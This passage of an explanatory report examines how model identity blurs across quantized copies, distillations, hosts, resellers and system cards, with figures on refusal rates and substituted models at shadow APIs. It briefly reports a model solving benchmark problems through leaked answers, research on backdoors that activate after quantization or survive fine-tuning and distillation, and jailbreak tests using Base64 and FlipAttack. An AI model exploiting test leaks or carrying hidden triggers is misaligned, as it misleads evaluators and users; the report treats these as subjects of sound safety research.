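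The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. The 6.2-point figure comes from an AI judge, while Kaya's own reading of a sample of replies gave an estimate of 19.4 points, with a confidence interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Many replies hit the length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended to count these as harmless.

Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which are nearly exact. The judge's verdict still changed on 3% to 10% of the forced-start prompts, although the overall rates stayed almost the same. A different answer to a single prompt is therefore poor evidence that quantization has harmed a model, so evaluators should compare rates over many prompts.

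To find out why the rates shifted, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors to the original weights. On average, these had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error reversed the direction of the shift. The result therefore depends on the particular errors in a copy, so the label "4-bit" is not enough to identify the copy tested. For example, the popular Q4_K_M format did not significantly change the behaviour of either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama, but another 4-bit format that uses the same space per weight made Qwen2.5-3B continue harmful replies 4.1 points more often.

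Ordinary capability tests would probably miss such changes. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests at full precision and 30.7% at 4 bits, although its accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions held up best of the five models tested. However, the five models' refusal rates at full precision ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a much wider spread than quantization caused in any of them. A buyer can therefore still use tests of the original models to judge roughly which one refuses more.

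That reassurance depends on nobody cheating. Kaya cites research in which attackers built models that behaved well at full precision and badly once quantized. Users also don't always choose the format, because hosts often quantize the models they serve.

### Small models under the name deepseek-r1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters (roughly, its weights), and six much smaller distilled models. It made these by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. DeepSeek gave the distilled models descriptive names, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

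Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, shortened these names. Its library lists the full R1 and the smaller related models together under "deepseek-r1", with a tag for the size. A user who types the name without a tag gets a model with 8 billion parameters in a 5.2-gigabyte file. To get the full R1, which takes up 404 gigabytes, the user has to add the tag "671b".

The tag for the small model did not stay fixed either. After DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that deepseek-r1:8B now fetched a model that DeepSeek had made from Qwen3. A week earlier, it had fetched the one made from Llama. Willison recommended a longer, more explicit tag, then added a correction because that tag fetched an 8-bit copy while the short one fetched a 4-bit copy. So two people who tested "deepseek-r1:8B" a week apart could have tested models from different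 families, neither of which was R1.

Safety results for R1 are easy to misapply in this situation. In one widely reported test, R1 complied with all 50 harmful prompts. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at China Unicom tested the six smaller models separately and compared each with the model they took to be its parent. They used multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, and a set of risky questions that the models should refuse.

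| Distilled model | Risk questions answered correctly, parent → distilled | Harmful answers, parent → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation tends to reduce safety. The first column mostly supports this, since four of the six models got worse, but four of the six improved in the second column. The 7B and 70B models became worse at recognising risks but also gave fewer harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues also used the wrong parent in at least one comparison. They compared the Llama 8B model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but according to Ollama's page, DeepSeek started from the base version, so the improvement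 in that row can't be attributed to distillation alone.

### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base

The R1 derivatives kept a famous name, but a company can also give a derivative a new name and leave out where it came from. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes AI programming software, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer found out within hours by inspecting the traffic from Cursor's software, where the model's ID contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed the connection, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026) that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

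The discovery depended on an oversight. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection in its previous model but not in Composer 2, and it quickly fixed this. It has been open about the base since then. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and describes two stages of further training, first mostly on code and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The second stage updated all of the model's parameters. Cursor names the same base on its page for the next version, Composer 2.5.

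A Cursor executive said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2. Compute measures the effort put into training, and EU rules use it to decide when a modified model brings new legal duties, but testers can't tell from it how much of the old behaviour is left. Fraser and colleagues changed their models' refusals with fewer than 15,000 examples, a tiny amount of training compared with Composer 2's.

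If Cursor had disclosed at launch that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, testers could have started with K2.5's known weaknesses and run the same prompts on both models to see what had changed. They still could not have applied K2.5's safety results directly to Composer 2.

### What Hugging Face records

Each model on Hugging Face has a documentation page called a model card. The publisher can name the parent model in a field called base_model at the top of the card's source file. A related field records whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. Hugging Face uses these entries to draw a "model tree" that links each original to its derivatives.

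Han and Takahashi used these tags to find about 2,700 derivatives of four popular small models. That count leaves out derivatives without a tag, and it can't show how many there are. The tags may also be wrong. Cisco warns that publishers can fake documentation or remove details from it, and that often nobody checks. A publisher can claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy. To estimate how complete the records are, researchers could compare the weights of a random sample of untagged models with those of well-known originals.

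### Comparing weights

Cisco released a free tool for such comparisons, the Model Provenance Kit, on 30 April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The tool first compares the two models' architectures, which takes milliseconds and settles many cases. But unrelated developers often use the same architecture, so in unclear cases it goes on to the weights and calculates five measures of similarity:

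- how the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) relate to one another
- how large those embeddings are
- the values in the small normalization layers, which fine-tuning barely changes
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- how closely the weights in matching layers agree, number by number

For the last measure, the tool takes a sample of weights from each model as lists a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|). This is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Two developers who independently train the same architecture start from different random numbers, so the similarity between their models' weights should be near 0. The similarity between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it stays close to 1.

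The tool combines the five measures into one score and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. It leaves out the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because unrelated developers often use the same one. Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, about half related, and it misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers, or rebuilding the vocabulary. The tool correctly identified all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantized copies. Cisco's list of difficult cases does not mention models whose makers had deliberately disguised the weights, so the tool may do worse when someone is trying to hide a copy.

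### Comparing answers

Outsiders couldn't have used this method on Composer 2, because Cursor did not publish its weights. They would have had to compare its answers with those of possible parents. The simplest approach is to test each candidate separately and accept any that is similar enough, but the chance of a false match grows with the number of candidates. If each test wrongly accepts an unrelated model 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, testing 50 unrelated candidates gives a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

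The model provenance set, which Qiu, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), tests the candidates together. Its aim is to return a small set that contains all the target model's true ancestors among the candidates, with a probability of at least 1 − α. The user chooses α, for example 0.05. The procedure works like this:

1. Send the same N prompts to the target and to every candidate. For each prompt, measure the distance between each candidate's answer and the target's, from 0 to 1.
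2. For each candidate i, compute tᵢ = (L̄ᵢ − L̄) / sᵢ. Here L̄ᵢ is the candidate's average distance from the target, L̄ is the average over all candidates, and sᵢ measures how much the difference varies between prompts. The candidate with the lowest tᵢ is the suspect.
3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates at random, separately for each prompt, and find the lowest t again. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the lowest t is at least as low as the real one.
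4. If p is at most α, the suspect is closer than chance would explain. Move it from the candidates to the provenance set and return to step 2. If p is greater than α, or only one candidate remains, stop.

Suppose three candidates have average distances of 0.30, 0.62 and 0.64. The overall average is 0.52, so the first candidate is 0.22 below it and will probably go into the set. If the test can't distinguish the other two, the procedure ends with one suspected ancestor.

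In symbols, if M* is the set of true ancestors among the candidates and M̂ is the set returned, the guarantee is

Pr(M* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α as N → ∞.

The guarantee covers only ancestors that the user included, and it holds only in the limit of very many prompts. The setting α does not directly control the error that the guarantee is about, which is missing a true ancestor. In each round, α limits the chance of adding a model when all the remaining candidates are equally close to the target. Whether the procedure finds a true ancestor depends on whether that ancestor's answers are measurably closer to the target's than those of unrelated models. A smaller α should in theory give better coverage, but Qiu and colleagues found that when there were ancestors to find, coverage improved with a larger α, because the procedure stopped later.

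The method nevertheless worked well in tests on 455 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 3 billion parameters. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates and α = 0.05, it found both in 96% of cases and returned 2.1 models on average. The results levelled off only after 15,000 to 70,000 prompts. Each prompt can be short, since one version of the method compares only the next token, but a provider might notice or block that many requests.

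Qiu and colleagues also suggest using a high p-value as evidence that a model is not a copy. But a high p-value means only that no candidate parent stood out, and the real parent may not have been among them.

### Qwen ancestry in NVIDIA's Nemotron models

In August 2026, Cisco and VAIL, another company that develops lineage tests, compared the two approaches on models whose parents were documented. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA made some Nemotron models from Qwen weights, some from Llama weights and some from its own.

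Cisco's tool compares models' weights, while VAIL's method compares their responses to fixed inputs. VAIL's method needs a model's probabilities for possible next tokens, which many hosted services don't reveal in full. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of the most similar models in a catalogue were Qwen models, using the nearest 15 of 184 for Cisco and the nearest 100 of 1,159 for VAIL.

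| Source of the Nemotron model's weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance (p ≤ 0.00002 for each). So traces of Qwen ancestry survive NVIDIA's further training and renaming.

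These are group averages, however. Measured by weights, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both among models made from Qwen and among those made from NVIDIA's own weights, so an investigator who measured 20% in a model of unknown origin could not tell which group it belonged to. The study also only confirmed relationships that NVIDIA had already documented. A stricter test would check how often a model's documented parent is its nearest neighbour.

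### Why distillation blurs ancestry

Comparing weights and comparing behaviour give different results for the models that NVIDIA made from its own weights. Qwen models are about as common among these models' neighbours as in the catalogue when the comparison uses weights, but more common when it uses behaviour. One possible reason is that NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, so a model could have learned to respond like Qwen without containing any of Qwen's weights. Chang and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, such as differences between the catalogues.

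Whether this would make Qwen an ancestor depends on the definition. Under Cisco's rules, a model descends from another if it was formally distilled from it, but not if it was only trained on text the other model generated. That distinction is hard to apply now that many developers distil by training a student model on the teacher's text. Qiu and colleagues define an ancestor as a model that someone customised, for example by fine-tuning or quantization, to make the target model. They do not mention distillation.

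NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made by training a Qwen model on examples prepared with R1. Chang and colleagues put AceReason-Nemotron-7B in the Qwen group, which is correct for the weights. A weight comparison should find the connection to Qwen, but it is unlikely to find the one to R1, which contributed only text.

Both kinds of ancestor can matter for safety. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted hidden behaviours in a model that survived later fine-tuning. In other experiments, specially constructed hidden behaviours passed from teacher to student through distillation. An evaluator who found such a behaviour in R1 would be sensible to check AceReason-Nemotron-7B for it too, although a record that traced only weights would not connect the two models.

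## The same model name at different hosts, resellers and interfaces

Two companies can run the same unmodified weights and still sell services that behave differently. A company can also sell access to a model that it does not run. So even a tester who has the right model name and version needs to know whose service produced the responses.

### Hosts, resellers and wrappers

A host, such as Together AI or Groq, runs another developer's open-weight models on its own machines. Large cloud companies also host closed models under agreements with the developers. Microsoft's Azure sells OpenAI's models, and Amazon's Bedrock sells Anthropic's. The host chooses the serving software, the chips, the precision of the weights and the maximum input length. It can also add its own safety filters, and it decides when to withdraw the model.

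A reseller passes requests to a developer or host and charges for the service. It may change nothing except the price, but it controls the connection, so it could shorten answers, alter the settings or send the request to a cheaper model. OpenRouter, a popular service that routes requests to many hosts, discloses where it sends them, while shadow APIs do not.

A wrapper is a product, such as a bank's help assistant, that passes requests to another company's model under its own brand and system prompt. It often adds retrieval and filters, and its users may not know which model they are talking to. Developers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai, also add instructions and tools that a programmer who calls the same model through the API does not get.

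*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, defines a service by its model version, provider, protocol, maximum input length, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. A safety tester can ignore the price but would want to add the filters and the precision of the weights. The study mentions that both vary between providers but doesn't list either separately in its definition.

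### What hosts disclose

According to Abraham and Bucknall, Azure applies content filters by default to the GPT-5 models it hosts, and OpenAI's own developer interface does not have these filters. Suppose a model fulfils 8 of 100 harmful requests, and Azure's filter blocks six of those eight answers. A tester would measure 2% on Azure and 8% at OpenAI. Both figures would be correct, but an OpenAI customer who relied on the Azure figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

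Precision is harder to compare because most hosts do not disclose it. Together AI states that it serves gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in MXFP4, the 4-bit format in which OpenAI released most of the weights. Groq serves a model of the same name without stating its precision, which may well be the same or higher. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes this information for each model. They take this as proof that the other six could do the same.

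Hosts also withdraw models on their own schedules. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere, a Canadian developer, retired its command-r-03-2024 model in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it for another eleven months. The longer schedule helps researchers who want to repeat an old test, but it also means a regulator cannot assume that nobody is using a model Anthropic has retired. For some Llama models, Groq has instead automatically sent requests for an old name to a newer version.

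Abraham and Bucknall scored the hosts on four questions about transparency. Six of the seven scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Hosts with the same score can disclose different things. Together AI is the only host that discloses precision, yet it scored the same as Groq, so it must have lost its point on something that Groq discloses.

Customers could learn more by testing the hosts themselves, but the contract may forbid it. Together AI, the one host that states its precision, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking" in its terms, which restricts the tests that could show whether precision matters.

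### One open-weight model at several hosts

The best-known comparison of hosts involves gpt-oss-120b. *GPT-OSS Provider Evaluation* (Liang, 2025) reported that, within days of the model's release in August 2025, an OpenAI employee confirmed that its performance and correctness could vary a bit between hosts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis then ran the model at each host on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and averaged 32 runs per host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) called some of the differences surprising.

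*AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, a blog post by ndurner, reports that the model scored lower on Bedrock than at the leading host. It scored 6.3 percentage points lower on GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), about 10% lower on AIME, and 4.9% lower on IFBench (a test of following instructions). On AIME, the model did equally badly on Google's cloud platform.

Comparisons with the leader exaggerate such gaps somewhat, because the leader is whichever host happened to score highest, and a different host led on each of the three tests. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the AIME result. The competition has 30 questions, so 32 runs produce 960 answers per host, enough to make a gap that large very rare if the services were identical. Hosts' reported scores have since risen, which suggests that some of the early differences came from faults they could fix. The choice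 of host still matters to buyers, and Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts in 2026.

These tests measure ability. There is less evidence about safety, although ndurner also found that security test results for the smaller gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 points or more between setups.

Hosts can get different results from the same model even when none of them introduces a fault, because they may use different serving software (the inference engine). *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared engines and found that accuracy often differed by several percentage points, which it describes as enough to change the order of a leaderboard. In its own sample, though, the models kept the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, because most of them were far apart in ability. The choice of engine therefore matters mostly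 when comparing models of similar ability.

The study also counted how often an engine's answer differed from that of a reference engine:

D = (1/N) Σ 1(y ≠ y_ref)

Here N is the number of questions, y is the engine's answer, y_ref is the reference engine's answer, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose both engines get 70 of 100 questions right, but the new engine corrects five of the reference's mistakes and makes five new ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but D is at least 10%.

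In many cases, D was larger than the difference in accuracy because some changes in answers offset each other's effect on accuracy or replaced one wrong answer with another. D can never be smaller, since accuracy cannot change unless answers do. Similarly, a particular jailbreak prompt may work at one host and fail at another even if the two have the same overall refusal rate.

### Chatbots and developer interfaces in the 2026 US election

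A company can also offer the same model through several interfaces. This became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026, when the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a test of how AI products answer voters' questions. The consultancy Dewey Digital did the research, taking questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and putting them to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

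*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. For 5.9%, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

McQue (2026) covered the test for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies in that story. Anthropic's spokesperson said the researchers had done part of their work through an API, the interface for programmers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately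 compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

Both statements could be true, because Anthropic was changing the chatbot at the time. In mid-October it announced that Claude would answer questions about voting logistics from a database kept by the nonprofit Democracy Works, which draws on state and local election offices. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that this would start later in the month. Anthropic also changed the chatbot's default instructions to improve its answers about how to vote. A comparison from early October could have found the two interfaces equally inaccurate, and one from the end of the month could have found the chatbot much better. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the Democracy Works information as also live in ChatGPT by 20 October.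 A program that calls either company's model directly presumably doesn't get these additions unless its maker builds them in.

A small comparison can also miss a real difference. If Claude's true error rate were one in three on both interfaces, and the researchers had 100 independent answers from each, the measured rates could easily differ by 13 points by chance. A safeguard that prevented a third of the errors on one interface would lower its rate by only about 11 points, so a comparison of that size could miss it. Outsiders can't check whether the two interfaces used the same version of the model, either. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running.

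A similar disagreement followed an election test in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that a Meta spokesperson called the findings "meaningless" because they did not exactly mirror what a person would typically experience with a chatbot. The objection has some merit. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that, shortly after the test, Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to the Claude chatbot would trigger a pop-up sending users to TurboVote, a voting information site. A test through the API can't detect a pop-up. But "meaningless" is too strong, because other companies build products on the API, and their users may get the same answers as the testers.

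Evaluators who test the public product instead may find that it changes during the study. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that partway through its study, from about 2 February 2026, Google's AI search returned lists of links rather than written summaries for some questions, especially those about elections. The researchers could not have scored the two kinds of answer in the same way.

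The web version, with the date recorded, is the right one to test for a claim about what voters are told, but the API is better for a claim about the model that other companies build on. The nonprofit's results came from a mixture of the two and appeared under product names such as "Claude", which most readers would take to mean the chatbot.

### Shadow APIs in research papers

In the election test, everyone agreed that Claude had produced the answers attributed to it. Researchers who buy access from an undisclosed source can't assume that their answers came from the model named. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not sell their models in every country, and some researchers who could buy access find it too expensive. Resellers offer the same model names in those unserved countries or at a discount.

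Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied these services, which they call shadow APIs. Their definition covers services that sell access to closed models in restricted regions, use the reseller's own credentials and do not publicly document where requests go. It excludes Azure, OpenRouter and software that only forwards a customer's own access key.

The researchers started with the papers accepted by two large AI conferences, ICLR and ACL, in 2024. Of these, 2,113 had published code, and 92 of those projects called language models through an API. In 21 of the 92, the code sent requests to at least one shadow API, which the researchers recognized because the code kept an official model name but replaced the developer's web address. They then searched GitHub for the same addresses, looked for further shadow APIs in the projects they found, and repeated this until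 no new ones appeared.

The search found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Because it followed links from one project to the next, the 187 papers don't give a rate of use. The figure of 21 out of 92 is closer to a rate, but it covers only projects with public code at two conferences, and finding a service's address in the code does not prove that every result in the paper came through that service.

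Most of the services would be hard to hold to account, because 15 of the 17 were run by individuals without a verifiable identity. Four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing, so nobody can repeat an experiment through them.

### Accuracy and harmfulness at three services

Zhang and colleagues chose three of the services, which they call A, E and H, for a closer audit between September and December 2025. They based the choice on popularity, accessibility and range of models. They tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints, and compared the answers with those from the developers' own interfaces. They averaged every result over three runs.

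On mathematics and science questions, services E, H and A were on average 2.6, 6.5 and 9.8 percentage points less accurate than the developers' interfaces. Some gaps were much larger than these averages. On AIME, service A's "Gemini-2.5-pro" scored 40 points below Google's.

The most striking result was for Gemini-2.5-flash on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams. Answers from Google's own interface were 83.82% correct, while those from the three services averaged about 37%. On a legal reasoning test, the services scored 40 to 43 points below Google's interface. All three matched Google's answers to the medical questions at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%.

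Three independent operators would be unlikely to get such similar figures by accident, so they may have shared a supplier or a technical fault. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. A shared setting or bug is also possible, because 11 of the 17 services they found run on open-source software for reselling access, mostly OneAPI and its derivative.

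For the safety tests, the researchers used harmful requests from two benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AdvBench, and disguised them with four known jailbreak methods. Another AI model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1. The table shows the cases for which they give figures:

| Model and method | Benchmark | Developer's interface | Shadow APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | JailbreakBench | 0.02 | 0.04 (A) |
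| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | AdvBench | 0.01 | 0.05 (A) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, FlipAttack | JailbreakBench | 0.90 | 0.67–0.68 (A, E and H) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, FlipAttack | AdvBench | 0.95 | about 0.82 (A, E and H) |

The "double the official score" result was a rise of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which one or two harmful answers in a hundred could cause. Gemini's scores fell by much more, and they fell at all three services.

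FlipAttack reverses the text of a request, so the model has to decode it before it can answer. A weaker model, or one with less time to reason, may get a lower score because it fails to understand the request rather than because the service is safer.

### Which models seemed to answer

Lower accuracy does not reveal which model produced the answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a set of probe questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the model the service claimed to sell. At three more, it was the right model but an unusually distant match. These were the closest matches:

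| Model sold | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as sold | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as sold |
| GPT-5-mini | as sold | as sold | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | as sold |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | as sold | as sold | as sold |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | as sold | as sold | as sold |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as sold | Gemma-2-9B |
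| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as sold | DeepSeek-Chat |

Some of the 11 mismatches are more suspicious than others. Four point to a small open-weight model from a different developer, as one would expect from a seller cutting costs. Two point to DeepSeek's ordinary mode when the customer had paid for its reasoning mode. Four point to a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller would rarely gain from that, so these may be mistakes by the tool or the reseller. The last points to DeepSeek-V3-0324, an earlier version of DeepSeek's own model, and DeepSeek itself has used the name deepseek-chat for many successive versions.

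Even in the cases that look clearest, the tool may have identified the wrong model. It matched GPT-5 at services A and E most closely to GLM-4-9B, which has only about 9 billion parameters. Yet both endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME. GPT-5 solves most AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, solved 3.33% when the researchers tested it by itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard tests, but it is hard to believe that such a small model did so here. The tool can only match an endpoint to a model on its reference list, and the distances for these two matches (20.9 and 23.5) were much larger than the distance between the official GPT-5 and itself (13.1). It seems more likely that the answers came from some other strong model, or from GPT-5 with something added.

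The overall result is unlikely to be due to chance, though. The researchers built six test endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute, and LLMmap wrongly flagged the first three in 3% of trials. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one false flag among 24 endpoints, not 11. The error rate may be higher on real services, where the substitute might not be on the reference list.

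Passing an identity test is weaker evidence than failing one. Service A's Gemini-2.5-pro matched the real model on LLMmap. It also passed a statistical test of whether its AIME answers came from the same distribution as Google's, even though it was 40 points less accurate on AIME. Gemini-2.5-flash matched at all three services but did very badly on the medical questions.

Customers can't rely on the price either. Service A charged the official price for the "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, and about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy, but with only 24 endpoints they could have missed a moderate one.

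### Different behaviour, substitution and deception

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three conclusions. If an endpoint's answers differ from the developer's, this shows that its behaviour differs but not why. They report evidence of substitution only when the endpoint's fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they treat that match as support, not proof. They use "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint sold under one name whose fingerprint matches another model, but the term does not establish that the operator intended to deceive anyone.

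The last distinction matters because a reseller may buy from another reseller. The company that takes the customer's money could believe that it is selling GPT-5 when its supplier has substituted another model. The researchers did not contact the operators for their account, because a warning could have changed what was being measured. They do not extend their findings to the 14 services they didn't audit.

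The audit does not show how many of the 187 papers contain wrong results. Zhang and colleagues chose not to repeat particular studies, partly to protect their authors' identities, and they do not treat the use of a shadow API as misconduct. Some of the papers may have used an endpoint that worked properly, as several at service E seemed to. In others, the conclusions may not depend on which model answered. For example, using the wrong model matters less in a paper that only uses it to tidy up a dataset than in one that reports the model's refusal rate.

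### Using safety results from other companies' services

If the service returned less harmful answers than the real model would have, as with Gemini-2.5-flash, a safety paper that relied on it understates the risk. If it returned more harmful answers, the paper may report a successful attack that fails on the developer's own interface, and the developer may waste time looking for the flaw. Readers can't correct for the error without knowing its direction, which varied in the audit by model and attack method.

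If a paper's code is public, readers can sometimes find the problem themselves by checking the web address to which the code sends requests, as Zhang and colleagues did. An unfamiliar address next to an official model name is a reason to ask the authors where the answers came from. The check only works if the published code is the code that produced the results.

Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to use the developer's interface where they can. Those who must use another endpoint should report its full address, the claimed model version and the date of access, and keep the raw answers. They should test the endpoint before the experiment and then daily or every few thousand requests, because a reseller can change its source halfway through. If the endpoint fails a test, they should not present its results as those of the named model.

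Most of this advice would also be useful for legitimate hosts. A paper that reports a refusal rate for "gpt-oss-120b" should name the host and, if the host discloses it, the precision. Researchers who want a result about the model itself can run the published weights on their own machines, but they still have to report the inference engine and settings. They cannot do this with closed models, so the developer's own interface is the best reference, although tests there do not cover what customers get through Azure's filters or another company's wrapper.

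## What model cards and evaluation reports say about the tested system

Most readers of a safety result know the tested system only from the document that reports the result. For a large commercial model, this is usually a system card, which the developer publishes at launch to describe the model, its tests and its safeguards. Results also appear in outside evaluators' reports, academic papers and leaderboards. All of these sources name a model, but readers often can't tell from the name which system was tested.

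### Model cards in 2019 and system cards now

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a one- or two-page record that was the forerunner of the system card. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. Their main concern was fairness. Commercial face recognition had made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and they wanted developers to report accuracy separately for different groups.

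Mitchell and colleagues' template covers the model's identity in a few lines under "Model Details": the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact address. The version entry should also explain how the model differs from earlier versions, so that readers can check whether they have the latest one, match known bugs to the right versions and compare models. The template has no entry for a system prompt, a separate safety classifier or the interface through which people reach the model. These mattered less for the small, single-purpose models in their examples, which detected smiles in photographs and insults in comments.

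Today's cards are far longer. GPT-5's card has forty pages, and Claude Opus 4.7's has more than two hundred. Some cards also report results under more than one set of conditions. For example, Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives cybersecurity test results with and without safeguards. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the tests without safeguards, but performed about the same with them.

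The interface can even change which of two models looks better. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports how often two Claude models acknowledged other points of view:

| Interface | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| API | 45.7% | 41.4% |
| Claude.ai chatbot | 52.9% | 60.2% |

The newer model did slightly worse than its predecessor through the API but clearly better in the chatbot, where a system prompt tells Claude to engage even-handedly with different views. Sonnet 5.5's scores on the two interfaces differed by 18.8 points, more than twice the difference between the two models on either interface. Anthropic similarly found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt.

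Cards also change after publication. In a revised card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 86.81% to 86.57%. It had found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. When it reran them with the leaks removed, only eight of the answers were still correct. The correction is small, but anyone who quotes a system card should give the card's date as well as the model's name.

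A model card can also rely on an earlier one. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 was an incremental improvement on Claude Opus 4, so the company ran a shortened set of safety tests and referred readers to the earlier card for details of its methods. This is a reasonable way to save work on a small update, but readers have only the Opus 4 results for any risk the shortened set left out.

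### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall measured how well documents like these connect to the models people use. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. It has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, chatbots, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring, plus four for hosts only.

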